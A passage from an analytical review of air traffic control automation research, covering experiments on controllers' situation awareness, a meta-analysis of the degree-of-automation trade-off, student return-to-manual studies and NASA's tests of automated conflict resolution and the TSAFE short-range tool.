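In *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, Sethumadhavan (2009) compared all four stages of automation in one experiment. Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator and divided them into four groups. The first group saw aircraft heights in colour. The second had software that highlighted possible collisions, the third had software that recommended how to avoid them, and the fourth had software that avoided them automatically.

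The simulation froze at random moments, and participants had to recall each aircraft's position, height, heading, destination and call sign. Wood (2009) reported in *Less automation better for controllers* that the people with colour coding did this far better than everyone else. When the automation failed, they also detected coming collisions significantly faster than each of the other three groups.

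Sethumadhavan then tested whether lower situation awareness could account for the delay, and found that it did. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, the dissertation on the experiment, traces the effect to two items in particular, altitude and destination. That makes sense, because someone who knows these for two aircraft has most of the information needed to predict whether they will meet. Participants who had lost track of them presumably had to look them up before they could see the problem.

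The link between poor recall and late detection is weaker evidence of a cause than the comparison between the groups, because Sethumadhavan assigned the automation but couldn't assign awareness. Someone whose attention has drifted will both forget heights and spot collisions late, so poor recall could be a symptom of drifting attention rather than the cause of late detection.

The failure also changed the job more for people with automatic resolution, who had to start looking for collisions when the software failed. People with colour coding had been looking all along, because it never identified collisions for them. Controllers would face the same out-of-the-loop problem, but this difference means the experiment can't separate the effect of lost awareness from that of less recent practice at detection. Every group had some help, so the experiment doesn't show whether colour coding itself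 harmed performance.

Sethumadhavan had expected people to be more careful after one failure and ran another scenario in which the automation failed again. According to Wood, the groups with more automation still had lower awareness and took longer to detect the second failure.

Thackray and Touchstone's students knew from the start that their aid would miss some conflicts. They were much slower than unaided students at its first miss but not at later ones. It may be easier to check a machine from the beginning than to start after it has failed once. Or seeing a failure may make people wary without giving them an up-to-date picture of the traffic. Doing the task themselves for 10 minutes, as people did in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's experiment, gives them that picture.

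### Eighteen experiments put in order

Results from other fields had been mixed. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggested that people recover best after an intermediate amount of automation, and some experiments found no harm from automation. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to know whether more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance after it fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

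A meta-analysis normally averages the size of an effect across studies. Few of the 18 papers reported one, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and then by how well people performed with them, counting two systems as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. With the usual correction for ties, it is

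$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_x)(P - T_y)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of systems, $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of ties in each ranking. The result runs from +1, when more automation always goes with better performance, to −1, when it always goes with worse.

Sethumadhavan's detection times are an example. The four groups make six pairs. The group with colour coding had shorter detection times than each of the other three, so three pairs have opposite orders for degree of automation and performance. If the other three groups did not differ significantly among themselves, the remaining three pairs are ties in performance. Tau is then −3 / √(6 × 3), or −0.71. A delay of two seconds and a delay of two minutes would give the same tau.

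These are the averages across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Three of the four averages were significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The average for workload narrowly missed, so that drop could be chance. The benefit while the automation works is the most secure result. The evidence that more automation worsens performance after a failure comes from nine experiments, five of which found that effect. Sethumadhavan's detection times are not from those nine, so they are separate evidence for the same pattern.

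Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that the damage grows when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, average tau rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 after a failure. The researchers argued that people keep the situation in mind when they choose actions themselves, and advised designers to leave people some part in deciding and acting wherever manual recovery matters.

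The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the table of individual results gives a figure for performance after a failure for only two of the six experiments. The boundary also doesn't fit the air traffic results well. Sethumadhavan's participants were already slower when the software only highlighted possible collisions. That counts as analysis, which is on the supposedly safer side of the boundary, as were the aids that led qualified controllers to miss conflicts. A designer who stops at highlighting conflicts probably reduces the loss of performance after a failure, but shouldn't expect to prevent it.

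Counting only significant differences also loses a lot of information, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, which the meta-analysis then counts as a tie. The meta-analysis gave Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of controllers a tau of zero on every measure, although those controllers detected one conflict better manually than with the faulty aid.

### The objection from nuclear power

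Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and many of the tasks were simple. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued that the evidence was weak for complex work. They tested the lumberjack predictions on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant, and did not find the trade-off.

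Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who included three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in the nuclear simulator, but argued that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. To contradict the lumberjack effect, an experiment has to produce the kind of failure in which the effect should appear and measure recovery precisely enough to detect it.

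In a response to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can use data of this kind to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that researchers can't infer from the parts. On that view, researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

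Both sides have a point, and separating aircraft lies between their cases. A single missed conflict is close to a laboratory task because it involves two aircraft, a fixed separation minimum and a short deadline. An outage in a busy sector, with colleagues helping and several systems down, is more like a nuclear control room. The laboratory results should therefore transfer better to missed conflicts than to outages. Qualified controllers also caught fewer conflicts with a faulty aid than with no aid, so expertise does not obviously protect people. But those experiments didn't test whether a more automated aid would have been worse.

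### Twelve seconds

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured the delay in seconds and tested far more people. They recruited 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia and gave half a low degree of automation and half a high one. The students received course credit or 40 Australian dollars, plus a performance bonus of 5 to 20 dollars.

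Each student first spent an hour judging whether 560 pairs of aircraft, each shown for 3.5 seconds, were in conflict. After a break, they had 25 minutes of training, half an hour of practice without automation and five minutes of instruction on the automation. The main experiment consisted of three 30-minute scenarios. The sector typically had eight aircraft in it at a time, and the students also had to accept arriving aircraft and hand off departing ones.

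The scenarios contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft at the same height came close to losing separation but did not. The low-degree software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including near misses. The student had to judge whether each pair would lose separation and, if so, intervene. The high-degree software resolved conflicts by itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, the software sent one of the two up 1,000 feet and logged the change.

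Both versions handled 24 of the conflicts correctly and missed the same six, two in each scenario. Nothing on the screen marked these failures. A student who noticed a missed conflict clicked on both aircraft, and one of them then climbed 1,000 feet.

Students with the high-degree software took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test result, is about 5 to 19 seconds. The share of the six conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly.

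In 12.1 seconds, two airliners flying head-on, each at 480 knots, get 3.2 nautical miles closer. In the earlier example, in which one aircraft turns by 30 degrees, this delay reduces their closest approach by about 0.8 miles, from 4.7 to 3.9 miles with two minutes' warning. With three minutes' warning, they would still be well clear. The delay is therefore large enough to matter when time is already short, but otherwise it mostly reduces spare separation.

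The delay is an average, and students varied widely. The reported effect size implies that students typically differed from their group's average by about 26 seconds, twice the gap between the groups. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen student with the high-degree software would be slower than one with the low-degree software about 63 percent of the time. The average also leaves out the worst cases, because it covers only conflicts that students resolved.

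The difference between the students' tasks could plausibly explain the delay. Students with the low-degree software had to keep judging whether highlighted aircraft would pass too close, the same judgement they needed to detect a conflict the software missed. Students with the high-degree software could leave that judgement to the software for most of the 90 minutes. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, because doing so would have interrupted the students more, so the experiment can't confirm that lost awareness caused the delay.

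The low-degree software had disadvantages too. Students using it more often tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict, and in real traffic each of these false alarms would be an unnecessary manoeuvre. The low-degree software also left people to resolve the 24 conflicts that the high-degree software resolved by itself. Griffiths and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of those conflicts, so we can't tell from the experiment which system would have led to more losses of separation overall. A 12-second delay on six conflicts might be worth accepting if people would otherwise have missed several of the other 24.

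### What workload, fatigue and trust predicted

The study's larger aim was to find out whether a person's condition beforehand can be used to predict a poor recovery. If so, a system could respond before anything fails, for example by changing how much of the work is automated.

Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. For each failure, they averaged the ratings from the two preceding pauses. They then tested separately whether, for example, students who were more tired than others did worse, and whether a student did worse when more tired than usual.

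The second comparison had most of the predictive value. The table shows how accuracy changed when a rating rose one point above the student's own average, with both groups pooled. The researchers' model uses odds, the chance of resolving the conflict divided by the chance of missing it, so the last column converts the results for a hypothetical student who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts.

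| Rating one point above the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict | Imaginary student, normally 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Fall by a factor of 1.75 | 70 percent |
| Fatigue | Fall by a factor of 1.40 | 74 percent |
| Trust in the automation | Rise by a factor of 1.36 | 84 percent |

Students who were, on average, more tired than the others also did slightly worse, with odds lower by a factor of 1.13 for each additional point of tiredness. Engagement predicted nothing in the pooled data, and none of the ratings predicted how quickly students resolved the conflicts they caught.

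The effects were stronger in the low-degree group alone, where a one-point rise in workload roughly halved the odds and made students 5.76 seconds slower. But a model that let the effects differ between the groups fitted no better than one that did not, so this is poor evidence that workload matters more with less automation. The two groups differed less in workload than the lumberjack effect would suggest. Students with the high-degree software trusted it much more, but their slightly lower workload could have been due to chance, and they were no less tired.

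The result for trust is surprising, because people who trust a machine more should check it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust rose as students better understood what the software would get right. But their models don't account for how long a student had been working. If students became both more trusting and more skilled over the 90 minutes, trust would appear to predict accuracy even if it had no effect.

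#### The results that did not replicate

In 2022 the same team published *Return-to-Manual Performance Can Be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, an experiment with 102 students and the same high-degree software. The high-degree half of the 2025 experiment repeated it closely with another 102 students, but most of the predictions failed.

In the 2022 experiment, students took longer to resolve missed conflicts when their trust in the software rose above its usual level, by 9.79 seconds per point among those who trusted it most. In the 2025 experiment, trust had no effect in the high-degree group, and higher trust was associated with better accuracy in the pooled data. In 2022, students with little fatigue also became 5.24 seconds faster for each point their fatigue rose, but this effect did not appear in 2025. Workload did not predict performance in 2022, but in the 2025 high-degree group,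 a one-point rise in workload lowered the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.51.

Griffiths and colleagues note that the 2025 students reported more fatigue and a higher workload. The fatigue benefit had appeared only in people who were not very tired, and the 2025 sample may have included too few of them to show it again. The two samples resolved missed conflicts about equally fast and accurately, which suggests that the extra hour of judging aircraft pairs at the start does not explain the difference.

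Chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Four ratings, two measures of performance and three effects for each (between people, within a person and the combination) make 24 tests, even before the researchers split the groups. If there were no real effects, about one of the 24 would be significant at the 5 percent level. Four were significant in the pooled data, so they are probably not all due to chance, but any one of them could be.

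A system that shifts work between controller and software according to trust or fatigue would have needed different rules in 2025 than in 2022. Workload is a more plausible signal, but giving the software more work when a controller is overloaded would probably make the controller slower to catch what the software missed. Controllers also couldn't stop every three minutes to fill in a questionnaire, so researchers hope to use eye tracking or heart rate instead.

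### Choosing people, checking tools and better displays

Another approach is to choose people who are better at stepping in. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first tested how well participants could tell conflicts from non-conflicts by judging when two aircraft would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then had participants supervise automation that handled conflicts partly or fully. Those with better manual skill were faster and more accurate when it failed. The procedure closely resembles that of the 2025 experiment, which also began with a test of manual judgement, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

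The finding fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor still needs the operator's skill. But it doesn't show that more practice would improve recovery, because people who are good at judging aircraft pairs may also be more attentive or more motivated. Manual skill also left much of the variation in performance unexplained. One possible reason is that, in the 2025 data, about 63 percent of the variation in accuracy and 85 percent of the variation in response time was within individuals, from one failure to the next. Some of that must come from differences between the conflicts. A selection test can only measure differences between people, so it could account for at most 37 percent of the variation in accuracy and 15 percent of the variation in response time.

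Bowden, Long and Loft (2024) changed the equipment instead, in *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools*. As the title indicates, operators could choose to use the tools to check the automation's work, and having them made failures less harmful. The software can keep doing the routine work while the person gets an easier way to inspect it. A voluntary tool makes checking easier for someone who has decided to check, but a supervisor whose attention has drifted may never open it. Making the checks compulsory would solve that problem but bring back some of the workload that the automation removed.

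A better display can help without any such decision. A radar screen shows traffic from above, so the controller has to read heights from labels. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) added a side view of the traffic, which shows height directly, and tested it together with an aid that suggests how to resolve conflicts.

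While the aid worked, it improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and lowered workload by 46.4 percent compared with doing the task by hand. The side view also improved situation awareness and lowered workload. When the aid failed for the first time, the awareness the display supported offset the drop in performance by 30 percent.

This fits Sethumadhavan's finding that people who lost track of altitude were slow to recover. The display restores some of what they had lost, at the information-gathering stage, where automation seems to do the least harm. But if the 30 percent is a share of the loss, more than two thirds of the loss remained. Onnasch and colleagues looked for a similar benefit from clearer displays across their 18 experiments and found none, though they thought they had too few experiments to rule it out.

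### What students can stand in for

Researchers use students mainly because they need many participants. With 102 people in each group, an experiment has about a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference the size of the 12-second delay. With 12 controllers split into two groups of six, the chance is about 10 percent. Testing every controller under every condition raises that chance, but by the second condition each controller has already seen the automation fail. Students are also easier to assign at random and less likely to bring habits from a particular control room. They are a good choice for testing whether one design makes people slower than another.

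These experiments are a poor guide to how many seconds a controller would need. In the 2025 experiment, aircraft held their height and speed until someone intervened, and resolving a conflict took two clicks. Nobody had to choose a manoeuvre, check that it wouldn't create a new conflict, or wait for a pilot to answer. The 12.1 seconds is therefore a delay in finding and judging the conflict. The other steps would take more time, and automation might slow those too.

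The software also failed far more often than would be acceptable in a control room. As in the experiments with controllers, the frequent failures probably kept people alert, which would make the student result an underestimate. But a controller with ten years of experience might recognise a dangerous pair of aircraft at a glance, which would make the result an overestimate. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, though only three of their experiments used experts.

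Experiments on students can't show the effect of losing a skill, because students have hardly had time to acquire one. Those in the 2025 experiment had practised the full task by hand for half an hour before the automation took over, so any harm in the next 90 minutes must have come mostly from what they were attending to. A controller who had supervised software for five years would be affected by both lost skill and misplaced attention when the software missed a conflict.

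## NASA's 2008 test of conflicts with little warning

In July 2008, Thomas Prevot and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California ran a test similar to the much later Australian experiments, but with working controllers instead of students and far more traffic. They simulated two and three times the traffic density of the day (written 2x and 3x), with software separating all the aircraft. The team scripted conflicts that appeared with very little warning, and the controllers had to deal with them, in some runs with help from a second piece of software. About 75 percent of these conflicts ended without a loss of separation.

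### What the first test left out

The main software came from the Advanced Airspace Concept, a plan that Heinz Erzberger developed at Ames. Under the plan, a ground computer would detect conflicts and send new routes to the aircraft by data link, without involving a controller. For each conflict, the software lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference and works out a flyable path for the first. If that path fails to clear the conflict or creates another, the software tries the next manoeuvre.

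*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes the first test of this resolver with people, in 2007. Four of the nine participants were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, and the others were pilots or students. In each half-hour run, a participant handled two combined sectors containing about 30 aircraft (1x), 60 (2x) or 90 (3x). Conflicts increase roughly with the square of the traffic, because each extra aircraft can conflict with all those already there. Homola therefore aimed for four times as many conflicts at 2x as at 1x, and nine times as many at 3x.

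The software detected the conflicts in every condition, and Homola told participants to trust it completely. In the manual condition, they worked out each new route themselves with a planning tool. In the interactive condition, they could also ask the resolver for a suggestion. In the third condition, the resolver worked alone. The table gives the average number of losses of separation per half-hour run.

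| Who resolved the conflicts | 1x | 2x | 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a planning tool | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Person with the resolver's suggestions | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Resolver alone | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

Participants walked out of four manual runs, all at 3x. One of the retired controllers abandoned both 3x manual runs. In questionnaires after the 3x manual runs, participants rated their peak workload at an average of 6.94 out of 7.

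The resolver did much better at 3x, but it still allowed a loss of separation about every nine minutes. It stopped generating solutions once a conflict was less than two minutes away. Homola called even the automated results unacceptable, and pointed out that the test lacked the full plan's separate component for short-range conflicts.

A better resolver would still need that component, because some conflicts arise with little warning. The resolver predicts each flight from its planned route, so an aircraft that turns or descends unexpectedly can create a conflict it did not predict. In *Automated Separation Assurance in the Presence of Uncertainty*, McNally and Thipphavong ran fully automated separation on traffic data from an en-route centre to find out which of these uncertainties lead to losses of separation.

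### A tool for the last two minutes

The short-range component is the Tactical Separation-Assisted Flight Environment, or TSAFE. Paielli and Bach's *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0* describes it as a research prototype of a program for alerting controllers. TSAFE is the second of three layers in the full plan. The first, the resolver, handles conflicts from about 30 minutes to 2 minutes before loss of separation, and TSAFE handles closer ones. The third is the collision-avoidance system that large airliners already carry, which gives pilots instructions when it predicts a collision within about 20 to 35 seconds.

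Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, explain why TSAFE can't simply be the resolver with a shorter deadline. The resolver starts by pretending that aircraft can change direction instantly, then corrects the route until it is flyable. That works when the conflict is several minutes away. In the last two minutes, the turn itself takes up much of the remaining time. An aircraft flying at speed $V$ and banking at angle $\phi$ follows a circle of radius

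$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan \phi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 480 knots and a bank of 25 degrees, the radius is 7.2 nautical miles, which is more than the separation minimum. Because the speed is squared, an aircraft flying 10 percent faster needs a circle about 21 percent larger.

TSAFE calculates these curves directly. It considers turning either aircraft or both, but leaves out speed changes because aircraft respond to them too slowly. If no turn can prevent a loss of separation, it chooses the one that keeps the aircraft as far apart as possible. Erzberger and Heere also wanted TSAFE to be simple and to run without the resolver's complex route-prediction software, so that a fault in that software would not disable both the resolver and its backup.

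The researchers proposed that controllers could hand a conflict to TSAFE at any time. Below a set time threshold, TSAFE would send its instructions to the aircraft without anyone's approval.

The head-on example shows how much time TSAFE saves by not waiting for a controller. Suppose the two airliners are 29 miles apart, 90 seconds from losing separation, and a pilot takes 10 seconds to begin a turn. With TSAFE's instruction, the turn begins after 10 seconds. A controller who sees the pair highlighted doesn't have to search for it but, on the earlier assumptions, still needs 20 seconds to decide and 10 to transmit, so the turn begins after 40 seconds. If the controller must also find the pair, it begins after 70. The table gives the closest approach for a 30-degree turn, including the time spent turning.

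| Turn begins after | One aircraft turns | Both aircraft turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (TSAFE) | 5.8 miles | 11.2 miles |
| 40 seconds (controller, pair highlighted) | 3.8 miles | 7.2 miles |
| 70 seconds (controller, pair not highlighted) | 1.7 miles | 3.2 miles |

Only TSAFE is fast enough when just one aircraft turns, but a controller who gets a prompt can also succeed when both turn away from each other. A descent started without delay would work too, but it needs an empty level, which is harder to find at 3x traffic.

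### Three controllers and about 108 late conflicts

In the July 2008 simulation, the resolver managed all the aircraft while the controllers watched a mostly dimmed display. Homola had explained after the 2007 test that full labels for every aircraft at 3x would overlap so badly that a person would spend nearly all the available time tidying the screen. The 2007 display therefore shrank the labels of aircraft that were not in conflict and faded their symbols almost into the background. It showed conflicting aircraft in white, yellow or orange, depending on the time left.

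Prevot and colleagues made some aircraft depart from their plans, for example by turning unexpectedly or starting a descent early. An aircraft that descends early may pass through a level where another is cruising, and the resolver cannot predict the conflict until the descent begins. In one condition, the controller had to resolve these late conflicts alone, while in the other, TSAFE issued a turn 90 seconds before loss of separation.

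The analysis used three current controllers and 48 half-hour runs. The runs averaged 2.25 scripted conflicts each, or about 108 in total. If 75 percent were resolved, about 27 ended in a loss of separation.

The controllers' workload was low, far lower than that of the 2007 participants who had to resolve all the conflicts at 3x themselves. Traffic density did not affect how many late conflicts they resolved. In the free-flight studies, by contrast, controllers missed far more conflicts when traffic rose from 11 aircraft to 17, but they had to find the conflicts themselves and also had routine work to do. In the NASA simulation, software did the routine work and a dimmed display made a highlighted pair easy to find, so the other aircraft, even ninety of them, were mostly obstacles to steer around.

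The test also left out the possibility that denser traffic shortens the time available for recovery, because the scripts largely determined how much warning controllers had. In the National Research Council's model, denser traffic has this effect as well as slowing the controller's recovery.

The finding of no effect is also imprecise. If half the scripted conflicts came at each density and the conflicts were independent, the data would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 16 percentage points in either direction. Assuming independence again, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 67 to 83 percent. Both ranges are too narrow because only three controllers handled the conflicts. A fourth who was unusually slow or quick could have moved the average noticeably, and three people are too few to show how much controllers vary.

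### When the controller and TSAFE both act

Controllers stayed involved in resolving conflicts even when TSAFE sent the first instruction. *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2009) looked closely at two of the scripted situations. When TSAFE was active, controllers tended to add their own manoeuvres to complement its turn, and they were more likely to move both aircraft rather than just one. Without TSAFE, they tended to give a single turn or change of height.

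Adding a manoeuvre can be sensible, since turning the second aircraft as well nearly doubles the closest approach in the head-on example. TSAFE may therefore have helped partly because it had already dealt with one aircraft, leaving the controller free to think about the other. Controllers without it had to choose the whole resolution under time pressure, and a single instruction is quickest to send.

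A second manoeuvre is dangerous if it is incompatible with the first. Prevot and colleagues recorded cases in which turns by the controller and the software counteracted each other. Suppose TSAFE turns an eastbound airliner 30 degrees to its right, towards the south, while the controller turns the westbound one 30 degrees to its left, also towards the south. Either turn alone would have moved the aircraft apart, but if both aircraft start turning at the same moment, they follow mirror-image paths and still meet.

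Better training in choosing turns would not prevent this, because neither instruction is a mistake on its own. The controller has to know what TSAFE has sent or is about to send, and has very little time to find out. Erzberger and Heere's algorithm avoids the problem when it turns both aircraft, because it calculates the two turns together, but it can't do that when a person chooses one of them.

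One way to prevent opposing turns is to give TSAFE sole control of both aircraft below the time threshold and lock the controller out. Another is to make TSAFE wait for approval, but that uses up the seconds it was designed to save. Homola and colleagues concluded that the organisation providing air traffic control needs final authority over TSAFE's manoeuvres. They also stressed that controllers need to be aware of the immediate traffic to make safe decisions in so little time. Final authority is harder to exercise without that awareness, because a controller who has been watching a dimmed display has little basis for overruling a turn in a few seconds. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a 2012 NASA simulation that tried four ways of dividing the work between controllers and automation.

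In one other case from 2008, the software predicted a conflict more than ten minutes ahead, but the display never highlighted it. Reaction time was not the problem, since ten minutes is ample for almost any resolution. The prediction was of no use to the controller because, on this kind of display, a pair that isn't highlighted looks just like traffic that needs no attention.

The dimmed display therefore helps controllers handle the conflicts it highlights, but makes any others harder to find. On a traditional radar display, a controller has at least some chance of noticing that two aircraft on converging tracks are at the same height. Sethumadhavan's participants recovered best when heights were colour-coded, and shrinking the labels removes the same kind of information.

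### The outage that the simulation did not include

The resolver kept working in all of these runs, so when an aircraft descended early, the controller had one urgent pair to consider while the software continued to separate everything else. The simulation therefore tested late warnings and, in at least one case, something close to a missed conflict, but not an outage, in which the controller would also have had to resolve the routine conflicts.

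There were many of those. They averaged 32 per half hour at 2x and 67 at 3x, compared with 2.25 scripted ones. Suppose the resolver stops but the display still highlights conflicts, and the controller needs 40 seconds for each one. The controller can then clear 1.5 conflicts a minute. At 2x, about 1.1 arrive each minute, so the controller can keep up. At 3x, about 2.2 arrive, and the backlog after ten minutes is

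$$\left(\frac{67}{30} - \frac{60}{40}\right) \times 10 \approx 7 \text{ conflicts.}$$

After half an hour it is 22.

Even at 2x, where the controller can keep up on average, some conflicts have to wait because the controller is busy 71 percent of the time. If conflicts arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 50 seconds before the controller starts on a new one. That delay hardly matters for a conflict ten minutes away, but it would use up more than half of a 90-second warning.

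The 2007 test offers a rough check on the assumed 40 seconds, because its participants had to resolve every conflict. Its traffic was similar, with 61 and 73 conflicts in the two 3x scenarios, an average of 67. In the manual condition at 3x, conflict resolutions added an average of 3,955 seconds of delay per run, and the average delay per instruction was 81 seconds. Dividing these averages gives about 49 instructions in half an hour, or one every 37 seconds, though this is only an estimate and participants varied widely. The backlog calculation leaves 22 conflicts unresolved after half an hour, compared with the participants' average of 28 losses of separation.

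The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores conflicts that the controller's own manoeuvres create, and there were probably many of these. Homola (2008), a conference paper on the same test, counted about 90 conflicts per run at 3x, compared with the 67 written into the scenarios. At 90 conflicts per half hour, the backlog after ten minutes would be 15 instead of 7. However, some conflicts still in the queue when a run ended were not yet due, and a sensible controller would resolve the most urgent first.

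The backlog's effect on safety depends on how early the controller learns of each conflict. If seven conflicts are already waiting at 3x and each takes 40 seconds, the controller reaches a new one after nearly five minutes. The 2007 display highlighted conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, which would leave time to resolve the new one. If the outage also stopped the detection software and the controller noticed conflicts only three minutes ahead, the aircraft would lose separation before the controller reached them.

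Such an outage would be much worse than anything in either test. The controller would have either a dimmed screen with nothing highlighted or a fully labelled one, which Homola considered almost impossible to work with at 3x. An estimate of forty seconds per conflict would be far too low, because the controller would also need time to find the conflicts. If data link had failed too, the controller would have to give every instruction by radio and listen for the reply.

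In the 2007 test, the resolver acted on conflicts up to eight minutes ahead, so if it had worked properly until an outage, most aircraft would be clear of each other for the next several minutes. The calculation assumes that aircraft keep arriving at the normal rate, but controllers in neighbouring sectors could hold traffic back. At 3x, the arrival rate of conflicts would have to fall by about a third to stop the controller's backlog from growing. Because conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, removing about 18 percent of the aircraft would be enough.

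It would also matter which part of the automation had failed. In the interactive condition in 2007, the software still suggested resolutions and participants only had to send them. They attempted about 109 resolutions per run at 3x, one every 16 or 17 seconds, which is fast enough to prevent the backlog. But that pace seems to have left little time for checking. Participants changed 9 percent of the suggestions at 1x and only 3 percent at 3x, although they rated the suggestions less acceptable at 3x. They probably approved some routes they would have changed with more time. There were still about four losses of separation per run.

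### Is 75 percent good?

Prevot and colleagues considered the result impressive but warned against designing a system around it. Both judgements are reasonable because they concern different jobs the controller might have.

A controller who helps to resolve three out of four late conflicts is a valuable extra layer of protection. When the resolver has already failed to prevent a conflict, this help cuts the chance of a loss of separation to a quarter, and the controllers achieved this at traffic densities that nobody had worked in practice. Even after a loss of separation, the cockpit system and the pilots' own view of the traffic remain.

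Failing one time in four is very poor for the protection that the whole design depends on. According to Homola, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2005 limit for the more serious kinds of controller error was 637 for the entire country, and the actual number was 681. If a quarter of late conflicts ended in an error of that kind, seven late conflicts a day nationwide would be enough to reach the limit. The country had about 50,000 flights a day at the time, so that is one late conflict for every 7,000 flights. Many of the losses of separation would be too mild to count towards the limit, but at 3x traffic there would also be far more flights that could have one.

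As in the earlier experiments, the controllers probably did better because failures were frequent, with a scripted conflict every 13 minutes on average. The runs also lasted only half an hour, about the limit Bainbridge gave for effective monitoring. On the other hand, the controllers were using unfamiliar tools at unfamiliar traffic densities, and they might have improved with months of practice.

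The layers are also less independent than they look in a diagram of the plan. Multiplying their failure rates would give a small number, but that number would be valid only if a fault in one layer left the others intact. The controller depends on the display, the display depends on the detection software, and TSAFE and the resolver both need correct aircraft positions. In the conflict that the display never highlighted, the controller's ability to resolve conflicts quickly made no difference, because nothing had drawn the controller's attention to the conflict.

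## NASA's tests of taking conflict detection away from controllers

The controllers in NASA's 2008 simulation resolved about 75 percent of the late conflicts, although software had been monitoring for conflicts on their behalf. They might have done better if they had been monitoring the traffic themselves, because they would already have known which flight levels were free and which flights would soon descend. Several experiments by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration provide evidence about the disadvantage of starting to assess a conflict only when the warning appears. None of them made the software miss a conflict or stop working, so they measure this disadvantage only while the automation works as intended.

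### A conflict probe for the second controller

Busy American en-route sectors often have two controllers. The radar controller talks to the aircraft, while the data controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and helps watch the radar. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) gave conflict-detection software to the data controller. Sixteen qualified controllers worked in pairs and took turns in both seats. Traffic averaged about 25 aircraft in the lighter runs and 35 in the heavier ones.

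In some runs, the two controllers had paper flight strips. In others, they had an electronic list that marked any flight with a predicted conflict but did not show which other aircraft was involved. The full version added a map of each conflict and let the data controller test a new route or altitude before anyone issued it.

Willems and Heiney report in their summary that more automation lowered situation awareness, but their detailed results are mixed. When asked during the runs which flights still needed a handoff, for example, controllers answered less accurately as automation increased. However, they answered questions about pairs of aircraft faster with the full version than with the list alone, and they knew least about where flights were heading next when using the list. None of these differences was significant at the threshold the researchers set to account for multiple comparisons.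 Controllers may have done worse with the list because it replaced their familiar paper strips without giving them a picture of the conflict.

The data were also incomplete because the first ten controllers did not work in every condition. The researchers filled in the missing scores with averages, which tends to hide real differences.

The pairs had 30 losses of separation, too few for a statistical test. Losses were more frequent but shorter with the full version of the software than with paper strips. Willems and Heiney thought this was because data controllers with paper strips moved closer to the radar and helped with immediate problems, while those with the software spent less time looking at the radar. They also suspected that some data controllers let a predicted conflict develop to see whether the software was right.

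An expert observer nevertheless rated some of the work slightly better with automation, including how clearly controllers communicated. Because the radar controller kept looking for conflicts in every condition, the study provides more evidence about distracting a helper than about relieving a controller of detection.

### Four stages of automation

In August 2012, NASA simulated four stages of automation, and in the last, software was responsible for detecting conflicts and resolving most of them. Mercer, Homola and colleagues describe the test in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*. The simulation covered five neighbouring high-altitude sectors around Cleveland. Five front-line managers from the Federal Aviation Administration each ran one sector, with a retired controller on call to help. Each stage had a day of training and then six 40-minute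 runs.

| Stage | Aircraft limit per sector | Aircraft with data link | What the software did about conflicts | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | None | Listed predicted conflicts | 2 |
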